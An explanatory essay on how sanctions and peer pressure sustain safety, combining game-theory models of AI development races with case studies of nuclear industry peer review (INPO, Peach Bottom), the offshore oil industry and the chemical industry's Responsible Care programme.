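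Punishment that also harms the punisher can work better when it is publicised. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) studies a simpler game in which two players meet once and each decides whether to cooperate. Ordinary punishment raised cooperation only when the target lost more than three times as much as the punisher. Cimpeanu and Han then let punishers announce what they had done, and added defectors who cooperate with anyone known to punish. When announcing barely reduced the punisher's payoff, about 70 per cent of players cooperated once the target lost 1.5 times as much as the punisher, and close to half cooperated even when the punisher lost more than the target. But nobody in this game could retaliate against a punisher who had announced itself, whereas players in laboratory experiments often retaliated when they could.

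### Punishing only broken commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a narrower sanction. Before a race, two developers can each offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then acts unsafely can be punished, but one that openly refuses to commit cannot.

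Punishers in this version act unsafely towards anyone who will not commit, so a refuser can no longer exploit a cautious rival. When the risk is 60 per cent, a refuser earns 30.8 instead of 61, while two developers that keep a commitment earn 51 each, before any deduction for arranging it. When the risk is 20 per cent, two refusers earn 61.6 each, more than the committed pair. Each developer now does best for itself by choosing whichever conduct earns the group more.

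Some developers will commit and then cheat, so the scheme still needs a sanction. When the sanction took 1 from the target and 0.3 from the punisher, cheats did badly. When it took 1 from each, some cheats survived. Han and colleagues suggest that marking down the cheat's public reputation might be more effective. In the published version of the paper, they distinguish their proposal from "soft law", such as codes of conduct that no government enforces, and say that voluntary commitments work only when someone can punish those who break them.

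Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets the results for the three arrangements side by side:

| Arrangement | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | Unsafe conduct spreads, as the group would prefer | Unsafe conduct spreads, against the group's interest |
| Sanctions on all unsafe conduct | Safe conduct displaces some useful risk-taking | Less unsafe conduct |
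| Sanctions only on broken commitments | Useful risk-taking survives | Much less unsafe conduct |

Both sets of simulations used 100 developers and the values given above for the prize, the length of the race and the earnings in each round. Developers responded more strongly to success in the commitment simulations (*β* = 1) than in the main punishment simulations (*β* = 0.01). The results for commitments also held when *β* was 0.1 or 10.

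Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when an outside institution, such as the European Union, did the punishing, so developers gave up nothing to impose the penalty. A penalty of 0.5, just enough to cancel the unsafe developer's extra speed, caused less over-regulation than a penalty of 1 but also reduced unsafe conduct less in the dilemma zone.

### When developers disagree about the risk

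The commitment scheme is attractive partly because regulators don't need to know how dangerous a technology is. But developers do need to know, and in the model they all face the same risk and learn from each other's earnings which conduct is more profitable. Real developers have to decide before anyone knows the risk, and they may disagree about it.

Suppose one developer puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 60 per cent. The confident developer expects 61.6 if both are unsafe and 51 if both are safe, so it refuses to commit. The worried developer then expects 0.6 if it stays safe and 30.8 if it doesn't, so it drops its precautions. The confident developer has in effect chosen the safety norm for both. If the worried developer is right about the risk, each loses about 20 per round compared with both being safe.

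If developers punished all unsafe conduct instead, the worried developer could impose its norm on the confident one. That would prevent the loss if the risk is 60 per cent, but suppress useful work if it is 20 per cent. Choosing between the two kinds of sanction therefore partly means choosing whose estimate should prevail, which the model cannot determine.

The scheme also requires careful developers to drop their safety precautions when a rival refuses to commit. A company may be unwilling to do that if it believes the precautions prevent serious harm to other people. If it keeps the precautions, the rival can exploit it as before.

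### How much depends on the other assumptions

The finding about over-regulation depends on how the model measures welfare. Averaging earnings per round rewards speed, because an early finish spreads the same prize over fewer rounds. Over a whole race, two safe developers earn about 5,100 each, while two unsafe ones earn about 5,133 each if no disaster occurs. If developers cared only about the total, unsafe conduct would be better for the group only when the risk was below about 1 per cent, and the innovation zone would almost disappear. The per-round measure makes sense if the winners can move on to another race, or if society benefits from having the technology sooner. However, it leaves out losses to people outside the race, and counting those would shrink the innovation zone further. Sanctions on all unsafe conduct may therefore do less damage than the simulations imply.

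Han and colleagues also extended the model to races among more than two teams. The dilemma zone grew, and the region where developers voluntarily choose safety disappeared, because an unsafe team is more likely to win when there are more teams. They did not include sanctions in these larger races, so the model doesn't show who would punish an unsafe developer when several careful ones could each leave it to another.

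The simulated developers never plan ahead but copy conduct that has worked well for others. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper on arms races and cooperation, objects that this leaves out the parties' strategic choices. An experiment with a similar race suggests that people respond to more than earnings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a player's own unsafe choice in the next. Players were somewhat less likely to be unsafe when the risk of disaster was higher, but this effect was not clearly distinguishable from chance in the regressions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in a similar race and found their behaviour more extreme and less varied than people's. Players in that game choose only between safe and unsafe moves, so it cannot show whether they would give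 up earnings to punish each other.

Punishers in the model also know exactly what their rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues report that their results hold if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose that round's earnings. This is a weak test, since a round's market earnings are at most 2.4, while the prize is worth up to 150 per round. It also does not cover cases where punishers miss most breaches or punish the wrong company.

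Finally, in the model only safe developers punish others, and only for unsafe conduct. The researchers acknowledge that a company might slow a rival just to get ahead, for instance with a cyber-attack. A sanction that lets the punisher overtake its target gives companies a strong reason to make false or exaggerated accusations.

### Disasters that strike everyone

A developer in the basic model can protect itself from disaster by being safe, so developers choose safety when the risk is very high. Han and colleagues found that the borders for short races stayed the same if the participants shared the damage. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a catastrophe lowers every player's payoff in the same way, so it drops out of the calculation of when to deploy a system. It therefore does not deter anyone from racing, however severe it would be.

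*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm the firm anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, 2026).

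This qualifies OpenAI's suggestion that shared damage encourages cooperation. Shared damage gives companies a reason to want restraint from everyone, but it does not make restraint worthwhile for a company acting alone. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may therefore support industry-wide rules, since common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues highlight remedies such as mergers, controls on resources, a cautious public competitor and ways for firms to bind themselves, but not penalties that firms impose on each other. The effect of controlling resources on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety.

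In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. In Han and colleagues' model, such a promise would be enough only at some levels of risk. When the risk of disaster is 70 per cent, a developer that is sure its rival will be safe earns 51 by being safe and about 46 by being unsafe, so it has no reason to cheat. When the risk is 60 per cent, it earns 61 by being unsafe, so the rival's promise has to come with a penalty for exploiting it.

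## Nuclear power: peer review among companies that share each other's losses

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the industry that it must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects and grades their plants. The utilities fund it, and their chief executives hold most of the seats on its board.

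In the models of an AI race, companies that share the damage from a disaster each want the others to show restraint but have little reason to do so alone. Nuclear operators were in a similar position, and they responded by funding a permanent inspectorate.

### Why one plant's accident costs every operator

Before 1979, the utilities had little to do with each other. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees reports that officials remembered each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". About 18 months before Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant had essentially the same failure, and a shift supervisor worked out the cause in time to prevent any damage. According to Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, nobody passed the information on to other plants. The operators at Three Mile Island therefore didn't realise they only had to isolate a valve that had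 stuck open.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, wrote in 2011 that public reaction to the accident had stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents, also makes operators pay for each other's accidents. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If damages exceed that, the owners of all reactors of 100 megawatts or more share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The law calls these payments retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95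 reactors in the pool, so it can raise about $15 billion. If that might not be enough, operators can owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of harm to the public. The damaged plant's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would therefore pay $474 million for an accident at another company's plant, however good its own safety record.

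The same rule weakens each operator's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution would reduce the expected claims on the pool by $950,000. A company with one reactor would save only $10,000 in premiums by taking it, while the owners of the other 94 reactors would save $940,000. The company has other reasons to avoid an accident, which would wreck its plant, but the other owners still have good reason to make sure it takes the precaution.

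Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were insuring each other, and he calls the Act a "suicide pact". The limit on their liability has since risen, so INPO's founders had less at stake under the Act than today's operators do. Utilities also share the cost of damage to each other's plants, because they insure against it through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

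### From the inspection to the chief executives' meeting

INPO was reviewing each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years when the National Commission studied it. A review team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The visiting staff could not inspect their own employer's plant.

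A team would spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, a week writing its report and perhaps another week discussing it with INPO's president. On site, inspectors looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watched the staff deal with simulated emergencies. They also considered whether the plant learned from its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to treat safety as box-ticking. The plant then had to write down what it would do about each problem. If the plant had performed poorly, INPO followed its progress more closely and arranged help from other plants.

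INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, and kept the grades from the public. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and showed them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Attendance was compulsory, and the other chief executives asked what that executive had done and how the plant would improve, Claims Journal reported in 2010. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

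This is a reputational penalty with a very small audience. People who live near a plant never see its grade, so they cannot react to it, but the chief executives know what the grade means and have money at risk if the plant fails. Confidentiality also makes it safer for operators to admit mistakes. INPO removes the plant's name and shares the lessons with other operators through a private website.

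Low grades also cost companies money. When the National Commission wrote, NEIL charged lower premiums to sites with better grades, which its staff could read at INPO's offices but not copy. NEIL also required the companies it insured to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight. No company had ever left INPO, and the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss withdrawing cover quickly if one did. INPO membership is therefore voluntary in law but very expensive to give up, unlike membership of schemes that had no practice of expelling members, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

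INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or roughly $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then in operation. Utilities pay according to the number of reactors they own, so none of them has to volunteer to police the rest. This largely solves second-order free riding. The money also allows INPO to match industry salaries and hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), conducts its own inspections. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of any serious problems INPO finds at a particular plant. A utility that ignores its peers can therefore expect the NRC, which has the power to close its reactors, to become involved.

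### Peach Bottom: a member that resisted

The best-documented test of these powers took place at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the dispute in a long letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company sent the letter to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988), so public records now contain an unusually full account of INPO's confidential work.

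INPO first warned the company's two most senior executives in December 1984, after an evaluation found that the plant's performance was declining. It brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a rating of 5. Inspectors found 431 shortfalls, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when managers responded defensively. In April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to meet the two executives privately, and a small team returned to the plant to check its progress.

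Meanwhile, the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for violations arising from operators' errors. INPO carried out another early evaluation that October and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. Internal investigators later heard allegations against essentially every control room operator. Witnesses described operators playing video games, and one said that everyone in the control room had been asleep at the same time.

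INPO's inspectors had found poor supervision and lax conduct, but they did not expose the sleeping. General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, did. They complained to managers first and went to the NRC when nothing changed. Operators can stay awake for a two-week inspection, so even a careful peer review may miss what people who work beside them every night can see.

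The chief executive then asked INPO to form a panel of five industry advisers, but the company submitted its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In August, Pate bypassed the executives and told a committee of the board that the plan might win permission to restart the plant but any improvements were unlikely to last. In September, the NRC's chairman gave the executives what his spokesman called the "strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and put its rating back to 5.

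Part of the dispute was about who was to blame. The chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had found problems only at the plant. The next day, the head of the consulting firm told Pate that the problems began in the corporate organisation and that he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. Pate saw the episode as another example of the executives' "inability or refusal" to face their problems, though he did not accuse either man of lying. As an outsider, he could not tell whether it was inability or refusal, just as competitors struggle to tell an honest disagreement about risk from indifference to it.

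INPO could not compel the company to give it evidence. When INPO asked to see the internal investigation in December, the company refused. After Pate insisted, it allowed one INPO manager to read the documents at its headquarters. In a letter the following month, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation" and said that the company had punished plant staff but appeared to have held nobody in its corporate organisation accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

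In his covering letter, Austin wrote that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. By March, the company had named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and the chief executive had announced his retirement (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988). The new nuclear chief, Corbin McNeill, was already working there on loan from another utility. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the former chief executive also left the board in October.

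The National Commission wrote that the affair taught the industry that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But the commission gives INPO too much credit for the shutdown, because the NRC acted on the reports about sleeping operators. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received a 5 after its December 1985 evaluation and kept running for more than a year.

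Much like Ostrom's irrigation communities, INPO escalated in small steps, from private warnings to letters, extra visits and finally an appeal to the board. It took more than three years to change the company's leadership, and for the last eleven months of that period the NRC was keeping the plant closed. Peer pressure probably helped determine who lost their jobs, but nobody can tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

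### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American plants have improved greatly since 1979. A year after Three Mile Island, reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time, and in the late 2000s they ran more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Claims Journal. The National Commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns have become much less frequent and that radiation accident rates have fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but such accidents are too rare for their absence to prove much.

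Better operation can also save a company money. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). A precaution that prevents one of these shutdowns every few years may cost less than it saves. Such savings reduce *G*, the gain from cutting corners in the deterrence condition, so a smaller penalty is enough.

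Khan (1998), in *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a computer simulation of how information flows between INPO and the industry. Khan connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility, so that lessons shared through INPO could change how the simulated plant performed. According to Camacho, the results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The simulation shows how shared lessons could improve a plant, but it does not measure how much INPO improved real plants.

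That would be difficult to measure because every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, which leaves no group of outsiders for comparison. Several other things changed in the same decades:

- The NRC strengthened its rules after Three Mile Island and continued to inspect and fine plants.
- Several states opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s, so plant owners could earn more by keeping reactors running.
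- Operators gained experience, and would have become better at running their plants without any grades.
- Demand for electricity caught up with a surplus of power stations in the 1980s, which Devanney considers the reason for much of that decade's rise in output. He still gives INPO credit for much of the rest.

Researchers could learn more by checking whether plants improve faster after a low grade, but INPO does not publish the grades. Peach Bottom received a 5, then a 4, then another 5.

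The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has said that INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Devanney, by contrast, complains that INPO treats safety as the overriding priority whatever it costs, and says that its dues are about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium. His comparison fits the figures. INPO cost about $950,000 per reactor in 2010, and the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC.

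Devanney would prefer that inspectors report directly to insurers and that plants choose among competing inspection companies their insurers accept. Competition could make inspections cheaper, but it would tempt plants to look for the most lenient inspector. His proposal therefore depends on insurers losing enough in an accident that they would reject lax inspections. It would also require Congress to repeal Price-Anderson.

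### Why other industries find INPO hard to copy

James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, gave a talk on the subject at Stanford University. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) attributes INPO's success partly to choices that others could imitate, such as involving chief executives, hiring people who have run plants well, and keeping INPO independent of both its members and the regulator. He also credits a forceful founder, William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory in practice.

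Other conditions are harder to reproduce. A single crisis had frightened every company in the industry. Utilities mostly served separate regions and did not compete much for customers, so a company gained little by exaggerating another's failings. That removes the danger in the AI race model that companies will punish a rival to overtake it. Utilities also ran essentially identical technology, so an engineer from one plant could recognise a fault at another, and a lesson from one usually applied to the rest. They had few trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, which complicates proposals for an AI version of INPO.

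These conditions also made it easier for members to agree on a norm. Companies with similar reactors and similar exposure to each other's accidents have less to disagree about than the unequal players in Reuben and Riedl's experiment.

### Fukushima and the limits of reviewing operators

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, nuclear companies around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises similar reviews. Washington's 1997 law review article, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, describes a collegial process in which staff from other plants carry out a technical review on site. Governments have been reluctant to accept anything more forceful. The International Atomic Energy Agency had long been able to arrange inspections with countries that received its help, but it had never carried out an uninvited safety inspection.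 In 1976, it replaced the word "inspections" in its rules with "safety missions".

In March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors lost the power needed for cooling, and three melted down. Ellis's list of lessons includes flooding, long losses of power, hydrogen control and emergency planning. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well staff operated their plants and had not assessed whether a plant's design could withstand such a tsunami. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design.

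A plant could therefore do well in a review and still be unprepared for the event that destroyed it. Reviewers who compare a plant with the industry's best practice can find where it falls short, but they are less likely to notice a danger that the whole industry has underestimated.

WANO also has less influence over its members than INPO does. Price-Anderson does not require American utilities to contribute to the cost of an accident in Japan, so they have less reason to insist on changes there. The reputations of American and Japanese utilities are still connected. According to Camacho, Fukushima led Germany to abandon nuclear power and ended hopes of a revival in the United States.

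### The oil industry's attempt

In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. The National Commission on the spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. It warned them not to put the institute under the American Petroleum Institute (API), their main lobby group. API had opposed rules requiring companies to have complete safety management systems, and one industry representative told the commission that API's standards reflected the "lowest common denominator" instead of best practice.

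In 2011, the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within API anyway, which left the Center without the independence that Ellis considers essential to INPO. The Center also relies largely on audits of companies' safety management systems, and has no equivalent of the meeting where chief executives see every site's grade and question whoever has done badly.

Some of its weaknesses would remain even if it were independent. Offshore oil companies range from global corporations to small independents, and their rigs move between wells that need different techniques. The Oil & Gas Journal points out that there can be more than one right way to drill a well, so an inspector from another company may mistake a reasonable alternative for a fault. Companies also worry that visiting inspectors will learn their secrets, or that collective action will lead to antitrust claims.

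Oil companies also don't insure each other the way nuclear utilities do. When the commission reported, federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken regulations. The law did not make other operators pay the excess. Mutual insurance funds had been proposed, but nobody knew whether they would work. BP's spill hurt other companies by damaging the industry's reputation, but they did not owe a share of its costs.

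Companies in the industry can meet higher standards when they have to. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation. It suggested that the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling in federal waters. A company that lost its membership could then no longer drill there, a threat comparable to the loss of insurance that keeps nuclear utilities in INPO.

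### Reactor start-ups that have not joined

INPO now faces a similar problem in its own industry. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactors, and most have never built a reactor. In April 2026, Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

Few of the others had refused outright. Oklo hoped to join that year, three companies said they might take part in INPO's programmes, two gave no clear answer, and two did not respond. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the three that might take part, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO was also talking to other new companies and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven. Many start-ups will not generate electricity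 for years, so they may still join.

Start-ups have some reasons to hesitate that older utilities do not. Scott Morris, an industry consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen INPO improve a plant's efficiency and are more likely to regard it as red tape. INPO also developed its standards around large conventional reactors, and some may not suit smaller designs. A start-up may therefore honestly believe it needs fewer precautions, or it may not want to pay for them.

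The NRC is relying more on the industry's own efforts. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans to reduce inspections, and says that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. That argument is reasonable for plants that INPO reviews, but not for a start-up that stays outside INPO, which could end up with less scrutiny from both organisations.

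Insurers may push some of the start-ups to join INPO, since insurers consult its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. But retrospective premiums apply only to reactors of 100 megawatts or more, and several of the start-ups plan much smaller ones. The owners of these small reactors would not have to help pay for an accident at a large plant, even though an accident at one of their own could turn the public against every nuclear company.

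## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies had no part in the accident, but Lenox reports that their shares fell too. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the proportion with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent.

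The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA, now the American Chemistry Council), responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The association wanted to improve its members' safety and environmental performance, improve the public's opinion of them, and avoid new regulation. It argued that regulation would cut pollution at a higher cost than the industry could on its own.

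Many chemical companies did not belong to the association. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members, which was not possible with INPO.

### A code that let each company choose its own norm

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, covering emergency planning, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and the safe use of products. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

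This made the code easy to agree on, since companies with very different safety norms could all sign it and keep their own. A CMA publication said that members "move at the pace that's right for them". But it also made the code hard to breach, because a company that barely reduced its pollution could say it had set a modest target and met it.

No one outside a company checked its progress. Each member assessed itself once a year and sent the results to the CMA, signed by its chief executive. The CMA's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote, and antitrust law limited the other penalties it could use. A CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, sent its own inspectors and could alert a regulator with the power to close a plant.

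The CMA relied mainly on embarrassment. Chief executives of leading companies pressured the laggards at quarterly regional meetings, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But the executives saw only what each company reported about itself, whereas nuclear executives saw grades from an independent inspection.

The programme required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group tested this by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. In 1996 the association introduced peer review of how members were running the programme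 at their headquarters and plants. The reviewers did not audit the company or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

### How King and Lenox measured pollution

King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test two opposing predictions about programmes without formal penalties. One is that members will improve faster than other companies, because they shame each other, exchange methods and come to see precautions as normal. The other is that membership protects companies, because after an accident or in a lawsuit they can point to the code as evidence that they were not negligent. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, a company may join for this protection and then make less effort, which economists call moral hazard.

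Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories above a certain size report how much of each toxic chemical they release. The study covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

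Adding up the pounds released would treat mild and deadly chemicals alike, so King and Lenox weighted them by toxicity:

*E* = Σ *w*꜀*e*꜀

Here *e*꜀ is the number of pounds of a chemical that a facility releases in a year, and *w*꜀ is 1 divided by the smallest accidental release that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The study included 246 chemicals that companies had to report throughout the period.

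Large plants release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. They scored each plant by the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Suppose that in one branch of the industry, plants with 200 employees normally release 50 weighted units a year. A plant of that size gets a positive score if it releases 70 and a negative score if it releases 40. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

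A company does not score worse on this measure for being in a dirty branch of the industry, so King and Lenox used a separate measure of how dirty each branch was. The company measure also leaves out accidents, which are too rare to show much about any one company.

### Who joined

Companies with more at stake in the industry's reputation were more likely to join. In 1990, members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

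Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier branches. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but there was no sign that it got worse. If the programme's reputation had mainly attracted polluters, King and Lenox should have found dirty companies rushing to join after 1990 and clean ones leaving to avoid the association, but they found neither.

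Some of the difference may also come from how pollution was measured. Members may have reported their releases more fully than other companies. They may also have needed fewer workers to produce the same amount, so a measure based on employee numbers would make them look dirtier than they were.

Companies with poor records may have joined to get help as well as to shield themselves from criticism, since they had the most to learn from other members. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* examines ten years of data from the industry and finds that companies' participation is consistent with wanting to sustain an institution that benefits everyone, rather than seeking benefits that only members receive. Companies with poor records could also have had this motive.

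Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared adverse selection in four trade associations' programmes, including Responsible Care. Lenox concluded from this series of studies that a programme without explicit penalties is likely to suffer from both adverse selection and moral hazard.

### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox next compared how quickly members and non-members reduced their relative emissions from 1990 to 1996. They controlled for each company's size, visibility and concentration on chemicals, how polluting its branches of the industry were, and its starting level of emissions. The starting level matters because a plant that has had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year without extra effort.

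Members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.8, but it was unlikely to be due to chance.

King and Lenox then checked whether the same companies did better or worse when they were members than when they were not. This controls for lasting differences between companies that join and those that don't. They still found no sign of a benefit, but members' slower improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Because few companies joined or left during these years, this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. They therefore put more trust in the finding that members did not improve faster than in the finding that they improved more slowly.

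The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, the pressure worked on companies that could not use membership to deflect criticism. Alternatively, members may already have made the cheapest reductions.

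The main comparison accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variation in companies' yearly improvement, partly because emissions tend to stay level for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

### Separating the programme from the companies that joined it

Responsible Care will look less effective than it is if companies with especially stubborn pollution tend to join, and more effective than it is if companies that already plan to clean up tend to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on the pollution being studied.

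The researchers give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has less extra work to do to meet the programme's goals, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing there has changed. The researchers used such influences from a company's other plants to estimate how membership affected a plant whose own circumstances had not caused the company to join. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, whether it had been in the programme the previous year, and how many other plants in the same branch took part.

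An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted over 20 per cent more than similar plants owned by non-members. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 2 and 5 per cent, which chance could explain, so most of the difference came from the kinds of company that joined. In the estimate that used all the plants, the likely range ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so any benefit was probably small.

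The version published in 2013 had a larger sample and a worse result, with membership raising a plant's pollution by about 16 per cent. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for plants that the programme had helped. In theory, a company with a lot to lose if the programme collapsed and the government stepped in might cut its pollution even while others free-ride. In the early version, membership clearly reduced pollution in only about 1 per cent of the yearly records for members' plants and clearly increased it in about a third of them. The effect was less harmful at dirtier plants, whose owners may have learned from other members.

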